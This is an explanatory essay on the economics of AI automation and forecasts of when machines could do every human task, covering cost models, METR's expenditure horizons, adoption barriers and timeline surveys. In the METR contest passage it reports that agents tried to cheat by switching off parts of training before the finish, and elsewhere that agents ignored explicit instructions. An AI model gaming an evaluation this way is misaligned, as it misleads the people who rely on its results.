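A machine can pass this test on every task and still be a bad investment because of what it costs to build and maintain. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues gave the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time visually checking the quality of their ingredients. A camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to develop and run. The researchers estimated that, across the US economy, only 23% of the pay for visual tasks goes to tasks that firms could profitably automate, even though the technology could do all the visual tasks.

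Several of the same researchers later studied how accurate a system a firm should buy. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that the best choice is often a system that does part of the task. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, because AI systems improve more and more slowly as developers add data and computing power.

They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much human time a system saves. An inspector deciding whether a part is sound faces one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely. After a system that is right 90% of the time gives its answer, about 0.47 bits remain. If the time she needs is proportional to the remaining uncertainty, the system saves her only 53% of it.

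The next table applies this rule to a firm that pays $200,000 a year for inspections, using the illustrative assumption that halving the error rate makes the system ten times as expensive.

| Accuracy | Yearly cost of the system | Wages saved | Net gain for one firm | Net gain for ten firms sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1,000 | $56,000 | $55,000 | $555,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $106,000 | $96,000 | $1,052,000 |
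| 95% | $100,000 | $143,000 | $43,000 | $1,327,000 |
| 97.5% | $1,000,000 | $166,000 | −$834,000 | $663,000 |

A firm that builds its own AI system does best with 90% accuracy and keeps people for nearly half the work. If ten firms share a system, each bears only a tenth of the cost, so they should pay for 95% accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore expect AI sold as a service to automate much more than systems that firms build for themselves.

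They applied their model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work has to be. Firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The two studies model costs differently, so the fall from 23% to 11% does not mean that automation became less attractive. Both figures may be too low for current technology, because general-purpose models can now inspect a photograph without special training, so the bakery might need little more than a phone and a subscription.

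### How far a budget goes

The cost comparison can change as a project continues, because a machine may run out of improvements it can find. In the model-training contest that METR studied, agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, called the expenditure horizon. If an agent achieves a 1% gain and then gets stuck, spending more on it doesn't raise its horizon above about $2,500, which is what the same gain would cost using people.

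The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these figures with the roughly $250,000 of human effort behind the whole contest. Over the contest, 82 improvements had cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The agents started near the end, after people had found most of the easy gains. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but that most only adjusted settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of training just before the finish.

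Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares AI R&D to picking apples. An agent quickly takes every apple within its reach, and a second copy of the same agent can't reach any higher. From a loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, he estimated that agents could advance an R&D problem by about a month of professional effort before they needed a stronger model or better tools. If he is right, a firm can't make up for a weak agent by running more copies of it.

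This trial is narrow evidence about research in general. METR (2026) had noted in April that training a model with 124 million parameters may have little in common with training one a thousand times larger, and that agents may have read about some of the ideas beforehand. METR tested only agents working alone, and it tested no models released after Claude Opus 4.8. A person who chose when to use the agent might do better than a person or an agent alone, though METR has seen people working with agents do worse than people alone.

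### Workflow, permission and use

At OpenAI, people have started to reorganise their work around agents. By October, two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times. Some teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. A hospital would find such a change harder because its records, staffing and insurance contracts are set up for people to do the work.

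Rules can also keep a capable machine out of use. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval for each one. The pilot, with the company Doctronic, covered about 190 common medicines, and doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The same software could presumably have processed a request from Nevada, but the law there did not allow it.

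A company's own rules can have the same effect. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run GPT-6 Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power they used for Astra in one kind of training fell by 59%. Increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the rule mostly changed which model did the work.

Adoption across the economy has been slower than at OpenAI. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. The Bureau later asked about AI use in any part of the business, so its newer, higher figures are not comparable with these. Under both questions, a firm that uses AI once a week counts the same as one that has automated a department.

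Employment figures show little sign so far that machines have replaced whole occupations. Dominski and colleagues found that from early 2023 to mid-2026, occupations whose exposure to AI rose more did not lose jobs overall compared with other occupations. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in exposure, mostly in office and customer service work. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these jobs did not rise, which suggests that firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline, and by their dating, agents came into wide use at work only in January 2026.

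### Is adoption bound to be slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a general-purpose technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more decades later, after giving each machine its own motor, rearranging the factory floor and retraining the workers.

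Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because good test results may not carry over to real use. They cite a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed about two-thirds of cases. Surveys in 2024 found that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

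Narayanan repeated the argument to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, in a talk that AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He allows for one exception to the wider theory, a sudden jump in progress, such as from AI improving itself.

The opposing view is that most of these barriers exist because current machines are hard to work with. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would find it easier to adopt a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a team and learns the job like a new colleague, than to rebuild their work around a chatbot. They might therefore skip the earlier systems and automate a great deal at once. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, Todd also expects far wider use once managers can instantly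 hire hundreds of digital workers. He thinks such agents could take on even years-long projects with a little oversight, because people can break those projects into shorter pieces.

The two sides disagree mainly about which of the seven steps better machines would change. The first column below shows how 100 hypothetical hours of exposed work shrink at each step. In the second column, machines become much more capable and reliable, but the same proportion of work drops out at each later step as in the first. In the third, they also reduce the effort of checking and fit more easily into existing work.

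| Hours remaining | Now | Better machines | Better machines that are also easy to check and fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done in a test | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Reliable enough | 30 | 81 | 81 |
| Worth the cost | 20 | 54 | 73 |
| Fitted into the work | 15 | 41 | 66 |
| Permitted | 10 | 27 | 44 |
| Used | 5 | 14 | 22 |

Use rises to nearly three times its old level in the second column and more than four times in the third. Even if machines could do all 100 hours perfectly and at no cost, people would use them for only 33 if rules and habits stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think the last few steps change slowly no matter what the machine can do. Todd and Aschenbrenner have to assume that these steps also stop limiting use, for instance because firms that use agents undercut those that don't.

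Some of the evidence that Kapoor and Narayanan cite points to limits in capability more than to slow institutions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents dropped promising ideas early, ignored explicit instructions and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew they were judging papers written by AI. But if later agents stop making these mistakes, this barrier will disappear without any laboratory having to reorganise.

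OpenAI's experience supports the opposing view in one respect. Its researchers each used half an agent-workday per day in May and 5.7 in October, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Use grew far too fast to have required a generation of retraining. However, these researchers are programmers at a company that makes the agents, and they can usually discard a failed experiment without harming anyone. A better test would be a field such as medicine or insurance, where mistakes hurt customers and regulators have to approve the use of agents. If agents became reliable there and use still grew by only a few percentage points a year, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor.

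## Forecasts of when machines could do every human task

Machines can often do a task years before anyone uses them for it. Most forecasts of a complete overlap are for the date when machines could do everything people can. How much that date matters depends on how far the last tasks that only people can do hold back the rest of the work.

### Why the last tasks matter

Suppose a consultant spends 90% of her time researching and writing reports and 10% discussing them with clients. If a machine does the research and writing instantly but she still has to discuss every report, she can finish at most ten times as many reports by spending all her time with clients. If the machine also took over nine-tenths of the discussions, she could finish at most a hundred times as many as she originally did. Automating this additional 9% of her original working time therefore raises the limit tenfold, just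 as automating the first 90% did.

The consultant can't make up for a missing discussion with a longer report. In a whole economy, people can often use more of one thing in place of another. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if they can't do it at all. Suppose that machines supply unlimited amounts of a share s of equally important tasks, and people move to the remaining tasks. If σ is below 1, output can grow at most by a factor of

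(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If machines do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 10 when σ is 0 and 100 when σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied models of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and concluded that when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however much the others improve.

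### Will there be a last task?

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) that as machines take over some tasks, the economy keeps creating new ones that people do better at first. They found that occupations with new job titles accounted for about half of US employment growth after 1980. If machines take over five tasks a year and five new human-only tasks appear, the number of human-only tasks stays the same, even though machines eventually learn each one. This balance lasts only while people learn new tasks faster than machines do. If machines learned just as quickly, they would do the new tasks from the start.

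Machines might never be able to do every human task, even if the list of tasks is fixed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) assume that tasks differ in complexity and that machines can handle more complex ones each year. Whether machines can eventually do every task then depends on whether there is a most complex task. In the invented example below, the complexity that machines can handle doubles every year. If there is a most complex task (the bounded case), each doubling covers another tenth of all tasks until none remain. If there isn't (the unbounded case), each doubling covers 29% of the remaining tasks.

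| Year | Human-only tasks, bounded | Human-only tasks, unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 3% |
| 15 | 0% | 0.6% |

Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse in the bounded case once machines can do everything, because an employer will not pay a person more than the machine costs. In the unbounded case, wages can rise forever if enough of the work is very complex. In this example, machines do more of the work at year 5 in the unbounded case, where they never take over all of it, than in the bounded case. We therefore can't infer from fast progress so far whether a complete overlap is coming.

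### Extrapolating time horizons

The simplest way to forecast a date is to extend the trend in time horizons. A forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time and the horizon at which machines could do every human task. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings required. The table starts from the horizon of about 40 hours that press reports gave for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026.

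| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (160 hours) | 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9 | 32 months | 63 months |

The third input is mostly guesswork. The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, originally based its model on horizons but later looked for a better basis. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon a machine would need even to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

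The required horizon might be fairly short, because people usually split long projects into pieces. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers an extreme case where agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size, with some copies managing the others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

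The starting point is also uncertain. Naam estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success for OpenAI's own research. Reaching a work year from there would take almost 13 doublings, or nearly four years even at the fast rate.

### Experts with a time limit

METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed a similar scale for all cognitive work. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t and the system has no time limit.

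A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and do most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, and a one-month AGI would found a company or make scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into shorter tasks.

In 2023, he thought machines were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. He guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which would let machines work coherently over several days in six or seven years. Extending the same guess to a work year gives about 2033. One commenter expected t to grow slowly at first, then faster as machines began to help with AI research.

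Nobody has measured t across a fair sample of cognitive tasks, so the method still relies on judgement. Another commenter objected that two tasks of the same length can differ enormously. He expected that language models would soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which would take a person about a month. But he thought they would never be able to do work like the month he had spent designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), when he had to develop his own concepts because nobody had written about the device. Ngo agreed that machines would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected them to do so over a shorter period than people would otherwise think.

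### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) forecasts how long machines would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do 100%.

1. He estimated how much more effective compute developers would need to train the second machine than the first. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was 10,000 times as much.
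2. He simulated how fast effective compute would grow as companies spent more and machines took over part of the research.
3. He read off how long the 10,000-fold increase took. The median was three years.

Effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year to do this. If it grew only tenfold a year, it would take four years. The result depends even more on the 10,000-fold gap, which Davidson based on indirect evidence such as how ability differs between animals with different brain sizes. At 22-fold a year, a 100-fold gap would take a year and a half to close, and a million-fold gap would take four and a half years. The starting date is also hard to determine, because no test covers enough work to show when machines reached 20%.

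### Text tasks by 2030

Mertens and colleagues used their worker ratings to forecast the failure rate of the best models. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, it fell at a rate that would halve it every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and they extended that trend to 2030.

| Quality of the answer | Projected success rate in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Acceptable without edits | 88% to 97% |
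| As good as an average worker's | 85% to 96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 78% to 91% |

The ranges reflect the length of the tasks. A rough check gives a similar answer. If models fail at 30% of tasks in late 2025 and their failure rate halves every two and a half years, they will fail at about 7% by the end of 2030.

Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because limits on computing power or a shortage of new ideas could slow progress. That holds only if progress does not speed up, and their data end before the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic. Even 97% success on written answers would be well short of every human task, because the projection leaves out physical work and everything else a worker does besides produce text.

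### Surveys and panels

In surveys, people who know the field use their own judgment to combine all this evidence into a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked each AI researcher for three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines doing every task. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50%.

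The 2023 survey put that year at 2047, down from 2060 in the previous year's survey. The date when machines could do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers had seen ChatGPT in the meantime, so some change was reasonable, but forecasts that move by 13 and 48 years in one year can't be very precise. The dates for tasks and occupations were still more than 50 years apart in the latest round, which is another reason for caution.

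The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Many of the panel's questions are about the next year or two, so its members' accuracy is easier to check.

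### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues favoured a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They take the speed-up minus one, so that no help counts as zero, and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that this quantity doubled every five months, and that a company would prefer AI to all its human programmers at a speed-up of 20 times. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. With the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives nine months.

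METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's mind in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They forecast two milestones:

- a superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI
- an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

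All of them now expect the first in 2027, and they put the chance of the second before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of the first milestone before 2029. They used several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
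| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple new model by Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an acceleration | 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's account of its own work. If those are wrong, several of the dates are wrong too. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed it from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

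Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the group's full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure makes the model fit but doesn't correct whatever assumptions made it wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

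Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but argues that this tells us little about other work. Progress in other work may require data that is slow to collect, and METR did not study that. He also thinks the reported speed-ups are implausible. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He says this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. That comparison leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution, so it understates the total effect of AI.

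Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in late 2026. If better internal AI mainly determined who was ahead, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. The blogger Zvi takes a position between the two in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

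Forecasts of when machines could do every human task have a poor record. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress instead. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025, with what happened.

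| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
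| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have done this in September 2026, when OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, though nobody had formally validated it by late October. He finds that the leaders of AI companies, by contrast, gave dates that were slightly too early, since what they promised in six months typically took six to 18.

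These misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem. Todd attributes many of his own to a single mistake, doubting that the faster growth since 2024 would last, and other forecasters probably made it too. The largest errors were also in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

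Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2.3 hours on the tasks METR then used. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of less than 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. METR had changed the tasks by then and newer models have come out since, but so far her correction looks too large.

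Ngo's 2023 predictions for the end of 2025 had mixed results. He expected that people would still be better than AI at carrying out a plan over several days, which fits the five-hour time horizon that Claude Opus 4.5 had then. He also expected AI to beat anyone at any computer task that an office worker can do in ten minutes. That was too optimistic, since agents still failed many of the two-minute tasks in OSWorld.

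The AI Futures Project has compared actual progress with its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to 75%. At 65%, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, the group judged that the speed-up of AI research was further behind the scenario than its other measures. In November, using METR's estimate, it judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. A change that large in three months suggests that at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

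### What counts as every task

Some of these dates are far apart because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast | What machines have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | All AI research, without people | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks, better than top experts | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
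| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Physical work is the clearest difference. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists tasks from the first survey of AI researchers, including folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker. A machine could reach both of the AI Futures Project's milestones without being able to do this. The word "virtually" also matters, because in the unbounded example above, machines cover 99% of tasks after about 13 years and 99.9% after about 20, but never all of them.

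The forecasts also make different assumptions about what people will do. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do slow it, the project's dates could be too early even if it is right about the technology.

Different definitions don't explain every gap between forecasts, though. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, since it requires AI to beat top experts, not just 90% of professionals. Yet the group gives it roughly even odds before 2028, more than 20 years before the panel's median date. The forecasters disagree about how AI will progress, and especially about whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon master everything else. Lifland and colleagues treat that as one more step of AI research, while Tadepalli thinks it could depend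 on slow work outside the laboratory. Faster progress on judgement tasks in law or management would support Lifland and colleagues, but another record in mathematics or programming would do little to settle the disagreement.
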